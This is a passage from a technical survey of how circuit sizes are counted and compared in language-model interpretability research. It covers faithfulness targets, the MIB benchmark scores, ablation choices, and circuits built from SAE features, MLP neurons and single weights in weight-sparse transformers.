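Other studies of large models give a cutoff or a ratio instead of a size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of nodes for each prompt in models such as Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Gemma 2 2B has 234 nodes, so its single-prompt circuits have between about two and about 70 nodes, depending on the percentage chosen. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) instead fixes how much performance the circuit may lose. In the same Gemma model, it removes edges until the loss has risen by half or accuracy has fallen by a tenth, so the circuit's size depends on those thresholds.

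Before searching for circuits, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further with a penalty on attention between tokens, until only 0.22% and 0.44% of the possible links between tokens remained active (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*). Prediction loss rose only slightly, from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B. They then ranked components and counted how many were needed to explain 90% of the logit difference. Across tasks in the two models, the sparser versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. An edge here is a link between two tokens inside one head, so the edge ratio can't be compared with the edge counts above. The smaller circuits describe the retrained models, and the original OLMo-7B may still need the larger ones.

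## Comparing circuits at equal faithfulness

Researchers can trade a circuit's size for its faithfulness, so a fair comparison between two search methods holds either size or faithfulness fixed, or measures both across the whole range. It also has to use the same faithfulness metric, prompts and ablation for both methods.

### Fixed targets and whole curves

One fair way to compare methods is to set a target faithfulness and find the fewest edges each method needs to reach it. The other is to plot faithfulness against circuit size for each method.

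| Edges kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A needs 300 edges to reach a target of 0.7 and 3,000 to reach 0.9, while B needs 1,000 for either. The two curves cross between 300 and 1,000 edges, so a paper that reports only one target or one size can't show that the ranking of A and B reverses.

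A faithfulness target also needs an upper limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit of features in Pythia-70m with a faithfulness of 3.48. This circuit would meet a target of "at least 0.9", although its logit difference is far above the model's. A range such as 0.9 to 1.1, or a limit on KL divergence, would exclude it.

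In the same study, a circuit in a Gemma model scored only 0.07. Lowering the cutoff to admit more features moved the scores towards 1, but not steadily. When scores rise and fall like this, circuits larger than the smallest one that meets the target may still miss it, which readers can see only from the whole curve.

### A benchmark built on the whole curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores search methods by their curves. Its circuit track has four tasks:

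- the name task;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt;
- grade-school science questions from a dataset called ARC, split into an easy set and a challenge set.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth, small model was trained to contain a known circuit, so its edges can be checked directly.

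For each pairing of task and model, a method supplies circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when every circuit matches the model. Mueller and colleagues separate the two because researchers had used "faithfulness" for both goals. CPR suits a search for parts that help with a task, while CMD suits an attempt to explain everything the model does, including how some parts make the right answer less likely.

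CMD is always at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, so a set of circuits that greatly outperforms the model can't do well on both scores. For the name task in Gemma-2, one method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These figures must come from different circuits, presumably one set selected by the signed effects of edges and the other by their absolute size.

The area scores do not require choosing a cutoff, but they give most of the weight to large circuits. Under the rule that approximates the integrals, the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges together get 60% of the weight, while the five sizes at or below 2% account for 3.4% in total. The scores for randomly chosen edges are consistent with this weighting. Their CMD is between 0.68 and 0.75, and circuits that recover nothing at any size short of the full model would have a CMD of 0.75.

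A method could therefore fail completely at every size up to 2%, match the model perfectly from 5% up, and still get a CMD of 0.034, close to the best scores on the benchmark. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges. In Llama-3.1 8B, even the smallest sampled circuit has about 1,600 edges if each head has separate query, key and value inputs. So a good CMD is weak evidence of how well a method does on circuits small enough for a person to read.

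### Converting nodes and neurons into edges

To compare circuits made of different parts, Mueller and colleagues convert everything into a weighted edge count. A whole node counts as all its outgoing edges. A single neuron, which here means one dimension of a node's output, counts as a small fraction of each of those edges:

$$|C|=\sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u\cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ the set of neurons in the circuit. If a circuit keeps a tenth of a node's neurons, each edge leaving that node counts as 0.1. Dividing the sum by the number of possible edges gives the circuit's share of the model.

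Under this rule, early nodes add many more edges than late ones. In the split graph of GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges and a head in the last layer has two. The 26 heads of the name circuit would count as 3,641 edges, or 11% of the model's edges, compared with 1,041 in Conmy and colleagues' version. Most of those edges lead into heads outside the circuit, whose outputs a node-level test overwrites anyway.

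Methods that select nodes do poorly on the benchmark, and Mueller and colleagues think the likely reason is the number of edges each node counts for. If so, the methods' low ranking partly reflects the rule for converting nodes to edges. A circuit of attention heads that looks large in weighted edges may still have few enough heads to explain one by one.

### Results and later submissions

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Several other methods came close.

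Their results also show that accurate scores for single edges don't guarantee good circuits. Measuring each edge's effect exactly gave the best CMD for names in GPT-2 small but one of the worst in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

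*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, including Edge Pruning. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and modified how it selected the final edges. The third scored whole paths from input to output. The table gives CMD for selected methods, with the three submissions in the last rows.

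| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Science challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Attribution for whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
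| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Average of several methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Stable edges, new selection rule | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. The averaged method raised the best CPR for names in GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43 but did not improve on the best CMD. The method that kept stable edges did very well on names and badly on the colour questions. The competition did not compare running times, so a small gain in the table may have required a lot of computation.

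### The case for a single size

Some researchers still compare methods at one fixed size. Geng and colleagues do so because a smaller circuit may preserve less behaviour simply by having fewer parts. A fixed size also suits a reader who has time to inspect only a limited number of edges. Comparing at one size also takes less compute. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their circuits, which limited how many thresholds they could explore.

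Comparing circuits at a fixed size risks choosing a size at which no method works. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives its main results for circuits with 5% of the edges and puts curves across sizes in an appendix. In one set of results for the name task in GPT-2, circuits tested on the kind of prompt they came from had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.40. On ordinary two-person prompts, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.07, and one found on prompts with filler scored 0.33. Neither circuit closely reproduces the model's behavior, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about which one better describes how the model works.

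### The same circuit under different tests

Equal faithfulness scores are a poor basis for comparing circuits if two papers measure faithfulness differently. Miller and colleagues identify six choices in an ablation test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace activations with, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the original signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

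Their retest of the 26-head name circuit started from the original procedure, which ablated nodes at specific token positions, used averages and gave 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher; median well above 100% with averages and specific positions |
| Use corrupted activations instead of averages | Lower, though the difference is statistically clear only for nodes |
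| Ablate at every token position instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| Average over a larger set of reference prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that begin with the repeated name | Higher than for prompts that begin with the other name |

The median above 100% is the hardest result to reconcile with the original claim. The name circuit was described as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the test that best matches the description. In that test, the circuit's output typically favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does.

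The replacement activations can even carry a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every activation is replaced with an average, the model performs at chance, picking the right sport about a third of the time. When the replacements come from corrupted prompts, both the fully ablated model and the circuit score 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The original researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the full circuit, so the 0% score doesn't contradict their findings.

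The choice of ablation during a search changes the size of the circuit found on the documentation-string task, as it did on the name task. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with corrupted-prompt ablation and with zero ablation, using the same threshold of τ = 0.067 on the logit difference.

| Ablation | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference (model 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
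| Zero | 177 | 3.35 | −2.895 |

The zero-ablation circuit is 81% larger but much less faithful. On the induction task, however, the circuits that Conmy and colleagues found generally matched the model better with zero ablation.

Geng and colleagues measured how much the ablation method affects the choice between circuits of equal size. They made variants of the year circuit by swapping some of its edges for others, then checked how often each variant picked a valid year on new prompts. With corrupted-prompt ablation, the less accurate variant had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs. With zero ablation, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-scoring circuits were on average about 26 percentage points less accurate than the lower-scoring ones.

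The check on new prompts used corrupted-prompt ablation, which gives that method an advantage. Geng and colleagues found better evidence about the cause in a further experiment, where they restored some of the signals that ablation had replaced. This reversed 96 of 100 persistent wrong rankings from their tasks. Ablation alters the inputs that the parts of a circuit compute on, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the altered inputs.

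### Failures that an average hides

The original study of the name circuit calculated faithfulness by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores for the same circuit. For example, suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a circuit gives 3.5 and 0.6. The first method gives a faithfulness of exactly 100%, because the circuit's errors of -0.5 and +0.5 cancel. The second gives 87.5% and 600%, with an average of 344%.

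Miller and colleagues see the wide spread in faithfulness between single prompts as a sign that the circuit works on average but fails on many individual examples. Wu and colleagues argue that most of the extreme scores come from the faithfulness formula, which divides by the size of the model's own effect. On prompts where that effect is small, a small error can become a very large percentage. They found that the worst scores do tend to occur on such prompts.

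This explains scores in the tens of thousands of percent well, but it less fully explains the spread of up to 50 points across the middle half of the prompts. It also does not make the average more informative, since the average in the example above is perfect despite real errors.

A researcher can avoid the unstable division in the usual faithfulness ratio by counting the prompts on which the circuit and the model predict the same token. Haklay and colleagues report this measure, "hard faithfulness", alongside the ratio. It does not account for how confident the predictions are, so it is best reported with KL divergence.

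### Circuits with too many edges or too few

Two circuits can reach the same faithfulness while one of them carries edges it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies three strict tests to six known circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the intact model's score.
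- Minimality: every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one.

For the third test, the researchers measure how much an irrelevant edge matters by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new edges and recording how much the score changes. Repeating this thousands of times gives a reference distribution. A real edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that removing it does not have a larger effect than 90% of the random removals.

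Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the documentation-string circuit passed only minimality. The name and year circuits failed all three, so they seem to include unnecessary edges and leave out parts of the model that hold information relevant to the task.

The researchers then removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. The year circuit kept the same faithfulness after losing about half its edges, and the name circuit did after losing about a fifth. If these are the versions with 262 and 1,041 edges, roughly 130 and 830 edges would be enough to keep the same faithfulness. The name circuit's faithfulness rose and fell during the removal, which the researchers link to its negative heads.

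Both circuits are still significantly more faithful than random circuits that contain 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size leaves out about a tenth of the edges that matter, and the loss evidently outweighs the benefit of the thousands of extra edges.

Testing one edge at a time can overestimate or underestimate how many edges a circuit needs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, but notes that the circuit may still work when several parts are removed together. Suppose one edge raises the logit difference by 1, another lowers it by 1, and the test allows a change of up to 0.5. Removing either edge alone would fail the test, but removing both would leave the logit difference unchanged, so single-edge tests would keep both edges even though the circuit doesn't need them.

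An experiment by Chen and colleagues on the three-edge circuit for the name task shows the opposite error. When they removed any one of the three edges from the full model, it still picked the right name at least 99.8% of the time, but when they removed any two, it did so less than 32% of the time. Someone testing the edges one at a time would conclude that all three were unnecessary.

### Different circuits of similar size

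Even a circuit with no spare edges may not be the only one of its size. Besides the two name circuits that share only 96 edges, Chen and colleagues found pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap (Jaccard indices of 5% to 11%) on eight other tasks. In the 20 name-task runs without a penalty for overlap, each circuit had about 3% of the model's edges, but the circuits together covered 20%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active together in the intact model, but their own figures leave room for doubt. When they removed the first name circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. The remaining model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, plus about 30,000 others. Either the second circuit can't work without the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched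 off. Neither possibility fits well with two independent mechanisms running at once.

The number of circuits also depends on how broadly researchers define the task. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges of the tiny circuit from the search, they found no accurate circuit for the name task as a whole. They did find accurate circuits, with less than 3.5% of the edges, when they searched separately on prompts that begin with the repeated name and on prompts that begin with the other name.

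Makou and colleagues show that a difference in circuit size can look like a difference in mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, at the same threshold, their circuits for copying less common words kept 3.2% of the edges (roughly 2,600), compared with 2.5% (roughly 2,000) for the most common words. The larger circuits could easily be taken to mean that rarer words need extra mechanisms.

Further tests did not support that inference. Edges found for only one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups 97% as much as on that group. The circuits also weren't equally good. Those from the rarer half of the words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common half, while those from the more common half reached only 71.7% on the rarer half. The smaller circuits were smaller partly because the search had left out edges that help with both halves.

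To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, and the circuits found for each task differed in both their edges and what they could do.

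## Counting features, neurons and single weights

A circuit of attention heads and MLP layers looks small partly because each node is large. One attention head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights in its four matrices, and one MLP layer has about 4.7 million. To see what happens inside these parts, researchers build circuits from features, neurons or single weights. Smaller units don't always give a higher count, because the circuit can leave out the parts of a head that the task doesn't need.

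### Features as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from features in Pythia-70M. They found the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks that rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is (usually zero), $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. There are 19 trained dictionaries, one for the embedding and three for each of the six layers (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Each dictionary has 32,768 features, 64 times the activation's 512 dimensions.

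The full graph has 622,592 possible feature nodes at each token, but only about 1,900 of them are active at a typical token. A sparsity calculation could use either number as the full-graph total, with very different results.

The main task is subject-verb agreement. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the score $m$ is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. Marks and colleagues estimate each node's effect on $m$ by averaging the gradient at ten points between the node's values on the two prompts and multiplying by the difference between those values. This resembles EAP-IG, except that EAP-IG varies the input to the whole model rather than only the node's own activation. A single gradient would be accurate enough for most nodes, but it underestimates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

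The estimate for an edge from node $u$ to node $d$ is the change in $u$ times the influence of $u$ on $d$ times the influence of $d$ on the score. Edges connect only neighbouring places in the model, such as a layer's residual stream and its MLP, or one layer's residual stream and the next. For an edge between residual streams, the estimate subtracts the effect that passes through the attention or MLP in between, because other edges already account for it.

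This layout can raise the node count, because a signal that stays in the residual stream for four layers passes through four dictionaries and can take up four nodes. A graph of heads and MLPs would show the same signal as a single edge. Marks and colleagues also count the same feature at two token positions as two nodes when the prompts follow a template. For other text, they add up a feature's effects across positions and count it once.

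### Cutoffs and error nodes

A node stays in the circuit if the absolute value of its average effect exceeds a threshold $T_N$, and an edge stays if its effect exceeds $T_E$. Marks and colleagues mostly used $T_N = 0.1$ and $T_E = 0.01$ for the circuits they drew, but they doubled both for the two easier kinds of agreement and used 0.4 and 0.04 for a circuit that continues number sequences. The sizes of the drawn circuits are therefore not directly comparable.

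In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes recover most of the model's score on agreement, while a circuit of neurons needs about 1,500 to recover half. In the conference version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added Gemma-2-2B, where the figures are about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. These scores cover only the last two thirds of each model, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences use different words from those used to find the circuit. The scores therefore don't show how many early features the task needs.

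The node counts also include error nodes. The Pythia dictionaries miss between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and one error node per dictionary at each token represents the missing part. An error node must pass the same threshold as a feature to enter the circuit. It counts as one node, although it is a 512-dimensional vector that would count as 512 neurons in the comparison circuit.

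Marks and colleagues call this comparison unfair to neurons and also report results with the error nodes removed. Removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs does limited damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the small circuits depend on some nodes that have no interpretation.

The circuits that people have read are even less faithful. To keep the number of nodes manageable, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the Pythia circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" had 86 nodes. Its faithfulness is 0.21, the same as that of the corresponding Gemma circuit, which has 223 nodes. The features and error nodes in their summary diagrams add up to 86 and 223, so both totals include the error nodes.

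*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes circuits from the same line of work as needing thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. The larger node count probably refers to circuits that recover nearly all of the behaviour, since it would otherwise be hard to reconcile with "fewer than 100 nodes".

A short list of features can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. They inspected all of them and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none.

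### How neurons caught up with features

The large gap between feature and neuron counts depends on an unusual definition of "neuron". Marks and colleagues use the word for any single coordinate of an attention output, MLP output or residual stream vector. More often, it means a hidden unit inside an MLP, after the nonlinear function and before the matrix that writes the result back to the residual stream.

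*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares hidden MLP activations with MLP outputs as circuit nodes in Llama-3.1-8B, on the same agreement tasks. For each kind of node, the researchers ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the top $k$, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. The circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs.

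The proposed explanation is that the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which favors using single units for single purposes. An output coordinate is a weighted sum of all 14,336 hidden units in the layer, and nothing in the architecture encourages one coordinate to have its own meaning. If that is right, the old comparison showed that features are better than arbitrary coordinates but was weak evidence about neurons. The same caution applies to the ratings Marks and colleagues collected, in which people found features much easier to interpret than "neurons", because many of those "neurons" were also coordinates without a nonlinearity.

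Changing the activations did not quite close the gap, and SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. The rest of it closed when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. For each prompt, RelP treats the model as if it were linear. It freezes the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the gating part of the MLP's nonlinear function at their current values. Where two signals multiply each other, it halves the gradient, so that the total attribution stays constant from layer to layer. The attribution of a neuron $v$ is then

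$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts. This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. The linear version serves only to rank neurons, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making the neuron circuits about as small as the SAE circuits. RelP helped SAE features much less, with a slight gain for MLP outputs and none for the residual stream. Some of the apparent advantage of features therefore came from a ranking method that did badly on neurons. Neurons matched features even though the counting rule favoured features, since the SAE circuits could also include error nodes.

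The count of 200 includes only MLP neurons. The test ablates MLP neurons outside the circuit and leaves everything else running, including all 1,024 attention heads. The count can be compared with the SAE circuits for MLP outputs in the same study, but not with the 100 nodes in Pythia, because the circuits from Marks and colleagues also have nodes for attention and the residual stream.

Neuron circuits are far less compact when counted in edges than in neurons. The researchers took the top 1,000 neurons, which allow about 500,000 edges on each prompt, and ranked the edges by how much of the output flows through them. The best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The paper calls this 10% of the candidates, although it is 20% of 500,000. The same tasks thus have a circuit of 200 neurons or a less faithful one of about 100,000 edges.

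### From 257 neurons to 23

The same study also traced neurons on single prompts. One prompt was a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand and kept every other neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the summed scores of the model's top five next tokens, which left 257. They then picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

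Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, the model named the capital of another state when the "Texas" group was suppressed. These tests are good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but they do not show that 23 neurons are enough to produce "Austin". The better figure for the size of the circuit is therefore 257, since 23 is only the number of neurons used in the explanation. The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

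A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is an old objection to counting neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic), Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output and found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron has the same effect on the output each time, so treating it as one node is reasonable.

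Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A small circuit for a fact may therefore be faithful but incomplete.

Other recent work counts the neurons a model needs for text in general. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse units of computation that can be described concisely. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reports one of that paper's tests on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. For each token, the test kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen blocks, which raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. The test left one always-active block intact, so the true number of neurons in use is higher.

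inneratom-ai then allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. As with edges, a falling percentage can hide a growing circuit. These counts cover whatever the model happens to be predicting, so they are not sizes for any one task.

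### One weight as an edge

A neuron in an ordinary model has thousands of incoming weights, nearly all of them nonzero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models that OpenAI researchers trained to have far fewer nonzero weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

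An edge in these models is one nonzero weight. A node is either a neuron, one dimension of an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. The smallest possible MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one dimension and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges.

The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

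To find a circuit, the researchers trained an on-off mask for every node, with a penalty on the number of nodes kept. They set each removed node to its average activation over the training text. The final circuit kept just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. They also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits before scoring it, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Such a correction makes the target loss easier to reach, so it tends to make the circuit smaller.

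The reported size is the geometric mean of the edge counts over the 20 tasks. By this measure, circuits in a weight-sparse model are about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. The ratio is roughly the same at every target.

Part of this ratio comes from how the edges are counted. The masks select nodes, and every nonzero weight between two selected nodes counts as an edge. If ten residual stream dimensions feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, however weak, while a sparse model may have only a few. A circuit with 16 times fewer edges therefore doesn't necessarily have 16 times fewer nodes. Pruning the weak edges in the dense model could narrow the gap, and the researchers say pruning edges directly would be ideal.

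### Nine edges, or four

The researchers fully describe one very small circuit, for closing strings. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One signal marks the presence of a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The last token attends to the opening mark, copies its type and predicts the matching one.

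This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. Its two neurons, query-key pair and value dimension have 41 edges in total, so the other 32 are not needed for this task.

The drawing for nested lists is smaller, with seven nodes and four edges, but it is simplified. The six dimensions it describes have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers also left out 11 attention dimensions and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. In a few places they removed parts that seemed redundant and scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. The nine-edge circuit is therefore the smaller of the two if the comparison requires a full description.

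The account of nested lists is strongly supported by a correct prediction about new inputs, which is better evidence for a mechanism than a low edge count. The account proposes that a head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers tested such lists on the whole model, it started to close nested lists wrongly, as did dense models of similar ability.

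These circuits are not typical in size. The researchers chose three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, uses seven query-key and value channels with 100 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers describe it only roughly.

The choice of ablation method also affects these sizes. In early experiments, corrupted-prompt ablation made good scores easier to reach, but the resulting circuits left out parts that the task needs. For example, in one version of the variable task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a circuit can omit the part that copies the name.

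The count excludes one component, a dense table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries that adjusts the models' predictions based only on the last token. The table has no nodes in this scheme, so a circuit can use it without becoming larger.

### Doubts and follow-ups

The mask training rewards a circuit for predicting the right token, not for matching the model's own probabilities, so a small circuit could do the task in a way that the full model does not. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's computation.

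The OpenAI researchers tested whether the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, and found that ablating a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance on its task. But they acknowledge that the circuits fail a stricter test, in which removed nodes take random values from ordinary text instead of their average. For now, nine edges is best read as enough to close strings, though the model may use more.

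*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a single weight is a sensible unit of explanation. It covers a weight-sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense Pythia-70m. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger share than in the dense ones. This supports counting single weights in sparse models but gives little reason to do so in dense ones. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits, so adding up the sizes of several circuits would count some weights more than once.

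Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers have not yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. Changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change shifted the dense model's prediction in the expected direction. This work is preliminary, and the edge counts still describe only the sparse model.

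Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further to make attention sparse, but the weights stayed dense. A head in a circuit from these models is as large as it was before the extra training, and a link between two tokens can involve all of the head's weights. "Sparse" therefore refers to attention in these models, not to weights as it does in weight-sparse models.

### Why these counts do not convert into heads

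The table sets some of these sizes beside the 26-head name circuit.

| Task and model | Unit | Size | Match to the model or task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Pythia-70M | Features and error nodes | Under 100 | Most of the score | Marks and colleagues |
| Agreement, Pythia-70M | Vector coordinates | About 1,500 | Half of the score | Marks and colleagues |
| Agreement, Gemma-2-2B | Features and error nodes | About 500 | Most of the score | Marks and colleagues |
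| Agreement, Gemma-2-2B | Vector coordinates | About 50,000 | Half of the score | Marks and colleagues |
| Agreement, Llama-3.1-8B | MLP neurons, all attention kept | About 200 | Nearly all of the score | *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* |
| Closing a string, weight-sparse model | Single weights | 9 | Nearly perfect on the task | *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* |
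| Name that appears once, GPT-2 small | Attention heads | 26 | 87% of logit difference | Wang and colleagues |

The string-closing circuit has two components, one head and one MLP layer. The 26 heads of the name circuit contain 5.1 million weights, not counting any MLPs. That figure is an upper limit on how many of the heads' weights the task needs, because it includes every weight in each head and the task may need only a small fraction of them. Finding that fraction would take a new search over individual weights.

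Features are even harder to convert, because they are not parts of the original model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. An edge from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it can therefore stand for thousands of neurons. They instead use transcoders, which replace the MLP's computation with features. Most graphs for single prompts are based on transcoders.

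The size of the dictionary also affects the count. A larger dictionary can split one feature, such as plural nouns, into several narrower ones, such as plural nouns for people and for animals. Suppose a feature has an average effect of 0.4 on a dataset, and a larger dictionary splits it into eight features that are each active on an eighth of the prompts. Each then has an average effect of 0.05. With $T_N = 0.1$, all eight drop out and the circuit gets smaller. If the researcher lowers the threshold until faithfulness recovers, the circuit has eight nodes in place of the original one. The count on any single prompt would not change, because only one of the eight features is active.

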